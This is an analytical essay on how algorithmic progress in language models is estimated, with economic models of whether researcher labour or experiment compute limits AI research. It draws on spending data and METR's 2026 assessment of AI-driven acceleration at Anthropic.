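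### When compute depends on the quality of the algorithm

Some developers have better algorithms than others at any given date, but a formula like the one in *Algorithmic progress in language models* treats them all as equally good. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this can distort the result, because developers decide how much compute to use after seeing how well their algorithms work.

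Suppose two companies release models in the same year, and the first company's algorithm needs half as much text as the second's to reach a given loss. If the first company trains on half as much text, the two models have the same loss. A statistician who sees only the losses and the amounts of text will conclude that extra text doesn't lower the loss, and will attribute all year-to-year improvement to better algorithms. If the first company instead trains on twice as much text as the second, its model does as well as the second company's would with four times as much text. The statistician will then overestimate the effect of text and underestimate progress in algorithms.

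The published rates of progress would be too low if the companies with the most data and compute also have the best engineers. But they would be too high if companies with better algorithms spend less because they don't need to spend as much to stay ahead. Whitfill ran simulations with the real dataset sizes and dates, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between dataset size and algorithm quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5.

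Some evidence indicates that the published rate is too high. In experiments with a fixed algorithm, the exponent for data is about 0.37, but *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives about 0.04. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so Whitfill suggests, as a first pass, that the published rate could be nine times too high. Ho conceded in the Epoch AI review that this was "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

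A ninefold correction is probably too large. Ho's 2024 formula usually had no loss floor, which makes the exponent look smaller but also shrinks the measured effect of time by the same proportion, so the ratio between the two barely changes. Dividing the whole rate by nine would reduce the total gain from 22,000 to about 3, which is less than the 7.9 that Gundlach and colleagues measured between an LSTM and a modern transformer even in very small models.

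One partial remedy is to estimate a separate effect for each developer. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, did this for ten major developers in a set of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. The differences were large. Microsoft's models used compute about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's 2.3 times. (Some of Microsoft's lead probably comes from training on text written by larger models, whose compute the data leave out.)

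Progress shared by all developers came to a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of the period, or about 3.5-fold a year. That is close to the 2024 rate, but nearly all the gain came between the first and middle parts. Among the major developers alone, the gain was only about 2.2-fold, and too uncertain to distinguish from no progress.

Estimating a separate effect for each company also can't remove all of the bias. Mertens and colleagues found that even within one company, a model near the top of the range used compute 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. If companies give their best recipes more or less compute than their other recipes, the problem that Whitfill described remains.

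### Old inventions at larger scale

A second fault would remain even if every developer had the same algorithms. The gain from an old invention can keep growing with compute even when nobody invents anything new, as in the comparison of transformers with LSTMs. The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that a formula in which progress depends only on time counts this growth as better algorithms.

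Because newer models are usually also bigger, a formula fitted to published models can count the benefits of scale as progress over time. If the formula has one exponent for all designs, large transformers will do better than it predicts from their size, and the difference can only be counted as an effect of time. Gundlach and colleagues therefore suggest that growth in compute, rather than the passing of time, may explain most of the measured progress.

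*Algorithmic progress in language models* addresses this possibility by testing versions of the formula in which the exponents change over time. These versions predicted held-out models almost as well as the preferred one did, so the published data can't settle whether gains grow with scale. In 2025, Ho and colleagues also had too little data to test this and assumed that gains are the same at every scale.

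Tadepalli took the part of the LSTM experiments' total gain that does not depend on scale, 2.6-fold over 11 years, and converted it to about 9% a year. This is much lower than the 2024 estimate, which the same comparison lists as 2.7-fold a year.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the usual formula is wrong but adds another explanation for the pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. With fixed budgets, they might instead have looked for improvements that work in small runs, as university groups already do to some extent.

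### 22,000 against 3,360

The 22,000-fold gain estimated statistically is 6.5 times the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed from experiments. This gap is smaller than the uncertainty in either number. A 3,360-fold gain over nine years means that the required compute halved every 9.2 months, which is well inside the statistical study's confidence interval.

The statistical total also starts in 2014, while the experimental total starts in 2012. If both yearly rates (2.83-fold and 2.1-fold) applied to all 11 years, the totals would differ by a factor of about 28.

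The two methods disagree more sharply about the transformer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates its gain at a factor of 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 46), or about a fifth of the total in logarithmic terms, and the estimate barely changes with scale. The experimental reconstruction puts the gain at a factor of 352, or 72% of the total on the same measure. Even if their totals matched, the two methods would give very different accounts of how the progress happened.

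Gundlach and colleagues list better data and tokenizers, many small innovations, and errors in their exponents as possible reasons for the gap. Their rough figures for data and tokenizers would together account for a factor of 5. However, the statistical study measured loss on Wikipedia and similar text, and better training data may help more with tests of knowledge and reasoning than with this measure. A mixture-of-experts gain that grows with scale could also explain much of the gap, or the statistical total may be too high.

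One direct comparison suggests that progress has been slower at a modest scale. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, and a small public project called nanochat now matches it for $73. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of about 6 in this 600-fold fall over seven years, leaving a factor of 100 for better algorithms, data and code, or 1.9-fold a year. At the 2024 study's rate, that gain would have been about 1,000-fold. This is a single case measured in dollars, but the smaller gain is consistent with progress depending on scale.

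Larger experiments could distinguish between the explanations. According to the curves fitted by Gundlach and colleagues, a transformer would need roughly 100 times less compute to match an LSTM trained with 10^20 FLOP. That amount of training compute is about four times the published figure for the big transformer of 2017. The statistical estimate of the saving is a factor of about 7. Training a well-tuned LSTM with 10^20 FLOP would show which estimate is closer. To measure the contribution of data, researchers could train old and new designs on both old and new datasets at several large sizes and compare them on the same tests.

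Solving the problem Whitfill raises would require either experiments that assign compute at random or an event that changed developers' compute without changing their algorithms. A delayed chip delivery might qualify, unless the developers responded by working harder on efficiency. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho also calls for larger-scale experiments and reports that a shortage of compute kept Gundlach and colleagues' experiments so small.

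## Economic models: more ideas than tests

Most AI researchers, like Gundlach and colleagues, have more ideas than they have the compute to test. Economists study this with production functions, formulas for how much progress a given amount of labour and compute will produce. They disagree mainly about how far researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking better.

### Ideas, tests and the value of compute

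Suppose a group has I ideas that its researchers consider worth testing, a budget of B FLOP for experiments, and an average cost of c FLOP per test. It can run B/c tests, so its ratio of ideas to tests is

I ÷ (B/c) = I × c / B

With 1,000 ideas, a budget of 10^23 FLOP and tests that use 10^21 FLOP each, the group can test 100 ideas, so the ratio of ideas to tests is 10. The ratio rises to 20 if AI assistants help its researchers think of twice as many ideas, or if a fair test takes twice as much compute. Either way, the group has to double its budget to get back to 10.

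Groups with little compute start with a higher ratio. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

Even when the ratio is high, extra compute has little value if the untested ideas are poor. A sensible group tests its best ideas first, so an extra test goes to the best untested idea. If each test uses 1 unit of compute, the group has 4 units, and its five ideas have expected benefits of 100, 50, 25, 12 and 6, then a fifth unit is worth 6. If the group had two ideas of each quality instead of one, the fifth unit would be worth 25, because the fifth-best idea would have an expected benefit of 25.

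When each test needs more compute, the value of an extra unit of compute can rise or fall. Better ideas are left untested, but each unit also covers a smaller share of a test. If tests in the first example needed 2 units each, the group would stop after two ideas. The next idea is worth 25, or 12.5 per unit of compute, about double the earlier figure. But if the benefits had been 10, 9, 8, 7 and 6, the same change would have lowered the value of a unit from 6 to 4. Larger tests therefore make compute more valuable only when a few ideas matter far more than the rest. That may well describe AI, since one change, from the LSTM to the transformer, accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed.

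### A funnel of experiments

Groups save compute by testing ideas in stages. In this example, the first tests use 10^19 FLOP each, roughly the arithmetic that went into the big transformer of 2017, and a tenth of the ideas survive each stage:

| Stage | Ideas tested | FLOP per test | FLOP in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10^19 | 10^22 |
| 2 | 100 | 10^21 | 10^23 |
| 3 | 10 | 10^23 | 10^24 |

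The total is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used GPU, can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, 1,000 H100s would finish the programme in about a month.

The first stage removes nine-tenths of the ideas using 1% of the compute. This works well if good ideas already look good at 10^19 FLOP. If an idea's benefit appears only at 10^21 FLOP, the group rejects it at the first stage along with the failures. To catch it, the group has to test all 1,000 ideas at 10^21 FLOP each. That takes 10^24 FLOP, about nine times as much as the original first two stages combined, and raises the total for all three stages by about 80%. If the benefit appears only at 10^23 FLOP, testing all 1,000 ideas at that scale would take 10^26 FLOP, or 90 times the compute of the original programme.

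The group could instead skip the first stage and use the same budget to test 110 ideas at 10^21 FLOP. If it picked them at random, an idea that works only at that size would have an 11% chance of being tested, compared with no chance in the funnel. But the group would also miss 89% of the good ideas that the first stage would have found. The better choice depends on how many ideas there are of each kind, which nobody has counted.

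### A formula with labour and compute

Ryan Greenblatt proposed a simple production function for AI research in April 2026, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

"Progress" is the speed at which algorithms improve, and "compute" is the compute used for experiments. Labour doubles if everyone at the company works twice as fast. Because the exponents add up to 1, doubling both inputs doubles progress. Doubling labour alone multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

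The formula also gives the marginal product of compute, which is the extra progress from a small addition of compute:

0.45 × (labour / compute)^0.55

In this model, the progress from an extra unit of compute depends only on the ratio of labour to compute. Doubling labour multiplies that progress by 1.46, and doubling compute as well returns it to its old level. A company that buys chips until the last one is barely worth its price would therefore want twice as many if its researchers became twice as fast, provided the price of chips and the value of progress stayed the same.

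The exponents are Greenblatt's guesses, and he considers two quite different pairs somewhat plausible:

| Exponents (labour, compute) | Progress when labour doubles | Labour needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.30 | 1.62 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 1.46 times | 3.5 times |
| 0.30, 0.70 | 1.23 times | 10 times |

Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also guessed that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research. Greenblatt expects his formula to hold only for changes of less than about thirtyfold in either input.

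In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* attributed about 80% of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to the use of AI. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objected that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to expand its experiment compute to match. He puts AI's share below half after accounting for that expansion.

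### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Economists express the answer to this question as the elasticity of substitution, σ. If compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to labour, a company that wants the same output reduces its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. At σ = 0, every unit of labour needs a fixed amount of compute, so extra labour without extra compute adds no output. Inputs are called complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Using a formula like Greenblatt's means assuming that σ is exactly 1, whatever the exponents.

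A more general formula lets σ vary. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is

progress = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Tom Davidson uses it in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* to work out how much labour can achieve while compute stays fixed. If both inputs start at 1, the results for several values of σ are:

| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
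|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 1.46 | 30 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, which leaves a ceiling set by compute. Davidson's example, with ρ at −0.2, is in the second row. The first column is almost the same in every row, so a company that had only doubled its labour could hardly tell which row applied to it. The rows differ greatly once labour has grown a hundredfold, but companies have no experience of such growth with compute held fixed.

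Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have shifted heavily towards compute, so Whitfill and Wu fitted

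ln(compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

with a separate constant for each company. They got 2.58 for σ, which means that labour can easily replace compute.

Their second model assumes that research requires near-frontier experiments, tests on the scale of the company's largest models. The number a company can run is its research compute divided by its training compute, times a factor x for what it can learn from smaller runs. The estimated σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, adding researchers without adding near-frontier experiments contributes nothing.

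An invented example shows how the same history can give both answers. Suppose the price of compute falls to a quarter of its old level relative to wages, and companies respond by using 32 times as much compute per researcher. Since 4^2.5 is 32, σ appears to be 2.5. But suppose also that the largest models now take 40 times as much compute to train. A near-frontier experiment then costs 10 times as much relative to wages, while the number of these experiments per researcher has fallen by only a fifth. Companies barely cut back despite the much higher price, so σ appears to be about 0.1.

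Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the models. The first has better data behind it. But adding training compute to the equation completely changed the estimate, which should not have happened if the first model were right.

The weakest part of the data is research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was a third of its training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of the total suggests a very different split. A wrong ratio would do no harm if it were constant, but a constant ratio also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments each company could run. The second estimate therefore depends almost entirely on changes in staff numbers, which include people who do no research.

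Later models mostly assume an answer instead of measuring one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats experiment compute as a separate input that could become a bottleneck if it strongly complements the abilities of AI models, and cites Whitfill and Wu for this possibility. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the extreme assumption that experiment compute alone drives algorithmic progress. The earlier *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) did estimate a production function from data, but for two computer vision tasks, well before companies were spending billions on language models.

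### Research in parallel

Hiring twice as many researchers helps less than making the existing ones twice as fast, because teams duplicate one another's work and some questions can't be studied until others are answered. Suppose a new design needs five rounds of changes, each based on the results of the last, and a training run takes a week. With a hundred extra machines, a team could try a hundred more variants in every round, but the work would still take five weeks.

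Likewise, one chip that is ten times faster is better than ten ordinary ones, though Greenblatt doubts the difference is large in practice.

Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising the combined research effort to a power λ of at most 1, and Tadepalli does the same in his October 2026 model of AI efficiency. If λ is 0.7, doubling both labour and compute multiplies progress by 2^0.7, or 1.62, instead of 2.

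This penalty also weakens the link between ideas and the demand for compute. Putting Greenblatt's exponents together with a λ of 0.7 gives

progress ∝ labour^0.385 × compute^0.315

When labour doubles, compute now has to grow by only 48%, rather than double, to bring its marginal product back to the old level. More ideas still make compute more valuable, but a company does not have to expand both at the same rate.

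### How much compute past innovations used

Economic models start from what companies spend, whereas Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, started from the innovations. He listed 36 that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pretraining, the main stage of training on text, and added up the compute for all the experiments in each original paper. The total was 4 × 10^19 FLOP for the transformer paper, including the variants, and about 6 × 10^20 FLOP for the FlashAttention paper.

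Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP. Most were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so their inventors did not have to train a model to check whether it would learn as well. But some needed a lot of hardware for a short time. ZeRO, a method of dividing a model's training memory among many chips, used machines with about as much computing power as 50 H100s.

About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. That was on the order of 10^21 FLOP, the size of one second-stage test in the funnel. About half would also have been possible on eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

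That conclusion may be too strong, because a paper about a successful idea usually leaves out the failures. In the funnel, one idea that passes every stage uses about 10^23 FLOP in its own tests. If it is the only one of the ten finalists to succeed, the group used 11 times as much compute to find it. Barnett acknowledges this gap, and also that many papers leave large-scale testing to others. But he points out that with less compute, researchers would have run smaller tests and stopped bad ones sooner, so they needed less than they used.

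A count of innovations also gives a minor change in normalization the same weight as the transformer. Weighting innovations by importance would not clearly help the argument for more compute, because the transformer was among those that used less compute.

Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the amount required rose about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys rose only 1.3-fold. At those rates, a group has to nearly double its spending each year to run the same number of tests. If Barnett's trend continues, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP per innovation by 2028, nearly as much compute as the whole funnel uses.

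### Hundreds of cheap tests

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published autoresearch, a system in which an AI agent runs experiments on a small language model on its own. According to VentureBeat, the agent changes the training code, trains the model for a fixed time, typically five minutes on a GPU, and checks the loss on text the model has not seen. If the loss is lower, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it undoes the change and tries something else. In one night it ran 126 experiments and lowered the loss by almost 3%.

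In a longer run, the agent did about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, Fortune (2026) reports. Together they cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Testing them on this second model matters because an agent that keeps every apparent improvement from 700 tries will keep some that were due to chance.

Five minutes on an H100 at 40% of its top speed is about 10^17 FLOP, so all 700 tests together would use less than a tenth of the compute of one test at 10^21 FLOP. An agent like this can think of changes as fast as a GPU can test them, and neither takes much compute at this size. Testing the same 700 changes at 10^21 FLOP each would take about 500,000 GPU-hours.

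A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun has a longer history. Contestants train a language model to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight H100s, starting from a GPT-2 design with 124 million parameters. METR (2026), in *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, analysed 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

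METR sorted the records by where the ideas came from:

| Origin of the idea | Speed-up | Share of the total, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or library | 6.7 times | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0 times | 32% |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6 times | 14% |

Most of the gain therefore came from known ideas that nobody had yet applied to this model. The first 20 records relied almost entirely on such ideas, and the only invention among them was the Muon optimizer. A third of the later records came from inventions. METR also judged that simple or moderately difficult changes accounted for a factor of about 21 in the speed-up, and deeper ideas for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

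Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. None relied on a deep idea, but neither did most recent human records. One agent noticed that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. The records don't show how many attempts failed before each success, how much compute the agents used, or how closely people directed them. In a later note, METR warns that people mostly report the successes in work of this kind, which makes it hard to generalize from them.

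### Getting more from each test

Better judgement about which ideas to test can save a lot of compute. If 10 of a group's 1,000 ideas are good, 110 random tests will find about one. Researchers whose choices are five times as likely to be good will find five or six, which would take five times the compute with random testing. But better judgement also makes each further test more likely to succeed and therefore more valuable, so a company may not want to buy less compute. With a σ of 1, as in Greenblatt's formula, better judgement increases the value of extra compute.

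Smaller tests save even more compute when their results carry over to large models. If a run a thousandth the size of a frontier run gives the right answer, Whitfill and Wu count a thousand useful experiments for the compute of one at frontier scale. This multiplier is their factor x. A constant x reduces the compute each experiment needs, but that compute still rises as the largest models grow. To prevent the rise, researchers or their AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs.

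Many results from small tests hold at larger scale. Muon, which is now used on very large models, came from the speedrun. Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested had small gains that did not depend on scale, so one small experiment was enough to measure them. Extrapolating to 2025 compute budgets, they estimate that these changes account for less than 10% of the total gain. But the transformer, which contributed most, was also well ahead of the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP. An advantage that grows with scale can therefore be visible in a small test, and the funnel loses only the ideas that show no advantage at its first stage.

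A group can rescue some of those ideas by testing each one at several small sizes. Runs at 10^17, 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP together use only 11% more compute than the last one alone. Suppose they give compute-equivalent gains of 0.15, 0.36 and 0.86. The idea is worse than the old method at every size tested, but if the trend continues, its gain will be about 5 at 10^21 FLOP. This works for gains that grow as fast as the transformer's did over the LSTM. Slower growth, such as the 25% per tenfold increase in compute that one group found for mixtures of experts, could be hidden by ordinary tuning errors. A reinforcement learning method may show no benefit until the model is good enough to start succeeding.

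Efficient code also reduces the compute needed for each test. A speedrun contestant can now run 31 tests in the time one took in 2024, which helps any group that always works on models of that size. But a company that trains frontier models can use the same improvements in its final runs, as Whitfill and Wu point out. If it uses the saved compute to train larger models, its near-frontier tests grow as well, and it can run no more of them than before.

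### When good ideas are scarce

Extra compute does little for a group that has already tested every promising idea. In Whitfill and Wu's model, new ideas can become harder to find as algorithms improve, and a company then needs ever more research effort to keep progressing at the same rate. There is some sign of this in the speedrun, where contestants began with many published ideas and, as they used these up, had to invent more of their own, which produced a smaller total gain.

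AI systems can quickly generate more ideas, but not necessarily more good ones. In Karpathy's two-day run, about 1 change in 35 was an improvement. Suppose an AI system expands the funnel's 1,000 ideas to 10,000 without adding any good ones. The ratio of ideas to tests rises tenfold, and the first stage takes ten times as much compute to find the same good ideas. A high ratio can therefore mean that a group is short of compute, or that it is bad at recognizing poor ideas.

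Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these is true of a particular company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's staff had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously slow the company's progress over the following 12 months. They had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed their minds several times during the assessment. Readers can't check their reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

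## Observations from inside AI companies

A company that had already tested its best ideas would have little reason to keep spending heavily on experiments. Budgets are therefore some evidence of whether companies have ideas they lack the compute to test, and budgets are harder to embellish than interviews.

### Where the money goes

OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024, and Epoch AI estimated that it spent another $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users). Final training runs accounted for about 7% of the combined total, and the rest of the R&D compute for about two-thirds.

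The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. OpenAI listed $1 billion of research compute that it was spreading over several years in its accounts, and Epoch AI assumed that the real expense in 2024 was $2 billion. Without that adjustment, the final runs' share of R&D compute would be about 12% instead of 10%.

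The cost of GPT-4.5 is a bigger uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that the model's final training run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The low values give a cost of $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion. Even $1.2 billion is less than a quarter of the R&D total, so most of the R&D compute probably went elsewhere.

Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared it with estimates of what the companies' released models cost to train:

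| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP probably differ because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail and researchers stop to debug them. If OpenAI's final runs kept chips twice as busy as its other work, their 10% of the spending would be 18% of the FLOP. The remainder also includes models that the companies never released, so experiment compute is smaller than the table suggests.

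Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can learn from the leaders which ideas work. MiniMax's spending fits that expectation, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on Hailuo, a family of video models, and falls to about 12% without it. OpenAI had 35 times MiniMax's budget, yet both companies spent most of their budgets on something other than final runs. The share spent on trials may therefore depend more on how companies develop models than on how many good ideas they have left.

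Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected spending on R&D compute for 2025 at about $9 billion, 1.8 times the 2024 figure. Barnett estimates that a group has to nearly double its spending each year to run the same number of tests. If so, OpenAI could run no more tests in 2025 than in 2024, despite spending $4 billion more. The estimates are rough, but they show how a company can expand quickly and still feel short of compute.

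According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute of all kinds in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. The share that will go to experiments is not public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that outsiders should be able to track three things, one of which is how labs allocate their compute.

### Testimony from staff and executives

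In 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that dividing GPUs among teams was painful because teams had so many good proposals for using them. OpenAI was then raising money for enormous data centres, so he had an obvious reason to say this in public.

Other people in the industry describe a different need, which is to test changes before an expensive run. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining at OpenAI, has said that some changes look good only at small scale. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, said that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it pays for a long run, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* on the news site Transformer. Ted Moskovitz leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, whose purpose is to reduce uncertainty before the company uses the compute, according to Air Street Press' *Turning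 compute into intelligence*. (Air Street is an investor in AI companies.) Even a company with only a few ideas would need such tests, because one bad change could spoil a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Heavy spending on experiments is therefore weaker evidence of a surplus of ideas than it first appears.

Interviews with Anthropic's researchers address the question more directly. METR spoke to about 15 employees for its 2026 report on the company, and Tadepalli drew on some of what they said in his reply. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of that reply, repeats several of those remarks. One researcher said people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works. Another said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

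The first remark supports the view that researchers have more ideas than they can test. The second supports it less clearly, since it includes ideas as a limit too. If AI agents write the code, researchers can set up experiments much faster, and whatever remains slow will feel like the bottleneck. These employees spoke to an outside evaluator, so they had less reason to argue for more chips than an executive does in public. But they worked for a company that was about to sell shares, and METR could publish only what Anthropic allowed.

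Wanting more compute doesn't prove that compute limits research. A team inside a company usually doesn't pay for its GPUs, so it has reason to ask for more as long as any test seems worth running. What executives give up to get compute is better evidence, because they do pay for it. A record of how research slowed or sped up after a sudden change in a company's compute supply would be better still, but no company has published one.

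### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They saw test scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, staff numbers, and internal surveys. Anthropic refused a few requests.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Anthropic's models rose on it 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was a little more cautious overall. It thought the rate of improvement on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not be surprising.

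Three newer internal models make it hard to maintain that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

Other choices also affect the estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. One possible reason is that, as METR itself warns, Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been slower than normal, which would make the later rate look better by comparison. If the normal rate were 25% higher than the 2023–2025 rate, the ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

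METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute was still growing, but steady growth produces steady progress, so it doesn't explain an acceleration. This is true even for algorithms whose gains grow with scale, because on straight scaling curves they also add about the same amount of progress each year.

If training compute kept contributing at its old pace, everything else must have sped up by more than 1.9 times. For example, if compute had supplied half of the earlier progress, the other half would have to rise from 0.5 to 1.4 units a year, or 2.8-fold. That is a large increase for the rest of the company's research to produce, and METR's team had considered a marked acceleration unlikely for this reason.

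METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and thought other causes had been important in late 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR did not think any of them could explain why it had lasted. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) METR heard that AI was mainly assisting researchers and made few contributions of its own.

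The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, employees using the best internal model estimated they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, with Mythos 5, the average was about half that. In Greenblatt's formula, a twelvefold gain in labour with no extra compute should make research almost four times as fast if the labour exponent is 0.55, or about twice as fast if it is 0.30. So either the employees overestimated their productivity, which is easy to do, or compute matters more than an exponent of 0.55 implies.

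Code output is another rough measure of productivity. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR applied several standard economic models to this increase, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. Kwa assumed that a line of code is worth as much as before, and colleagues at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

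METR tentatively found no bottleneck in sight for either training compute or experiment compute. If this is right, it is evidence against a severe shortage of experiment compute at Anthropic. But a company's research can depend heavily on compute without a bottleneck appearing, if the company can buy or reallocate chips whenever it needs them.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's heavy redactions to METR's roughly 100-page report in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

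Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, mentions two employees of Anthropic's rivals, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, among those who doubted the result. The sceptics objected that it lacked rigour, partly because of the redactions, and that spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities. METR's finding on training compute answers only part of the second objection, because the spending also covers experiments.

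### How much credit belongs to experiment compute

Tadepalli's objection begins at this gap. If AI made Anthropic's researchers K times as productive, and the price of compute stayed constant, the company should also have used K times as much experiment compute. By Greenblatt's formula, progress then speeds up by

K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K

On a logarithmic scale, AI accounts for 55% of their combined effect and the extra compute for 45%. Applying that split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to compute, leaving 20% for other causes.

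The argument infers the growth in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives, and the constant price is its weakest assumption. Extra compute for experiments has to come from new chips, from training or from serving customers, and each further chip is likely to cost more or to give up something more valuable. Suppose the price rises in proportion to compute^η, where η is zero if the price is constant. A company expands until the extra progress from one more unit is just worth the price, so

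(labour / compute)^0.55 ∝ compute^η

and therefore compute ∝ labour^(0.55 / (0.55 + η)). The faster the price rises, the less the company expands, and the more of the credit goes to AI:

| Price rise with each doubling of compute | Compute when labour doubles | AI's share | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.0 times | 44% | 36% |
| 15% | 1.7 times | 50% | 30% |
| 50% | 1.4 times | 57% | 23% |
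| 100% | 1.3 times | 62% | 18% |
| 150% | 1.2 times | 64% | 16% |

A price rise of only 15% per doubling brings AI's share back to half. That seems a small rise for a company that, as Epoch AI notes, was hurrying to secure more compute for its customers. Tadepalli's claim that AI's share is below half is therefore easily overturned, but compute still plays a substantial role in every row.

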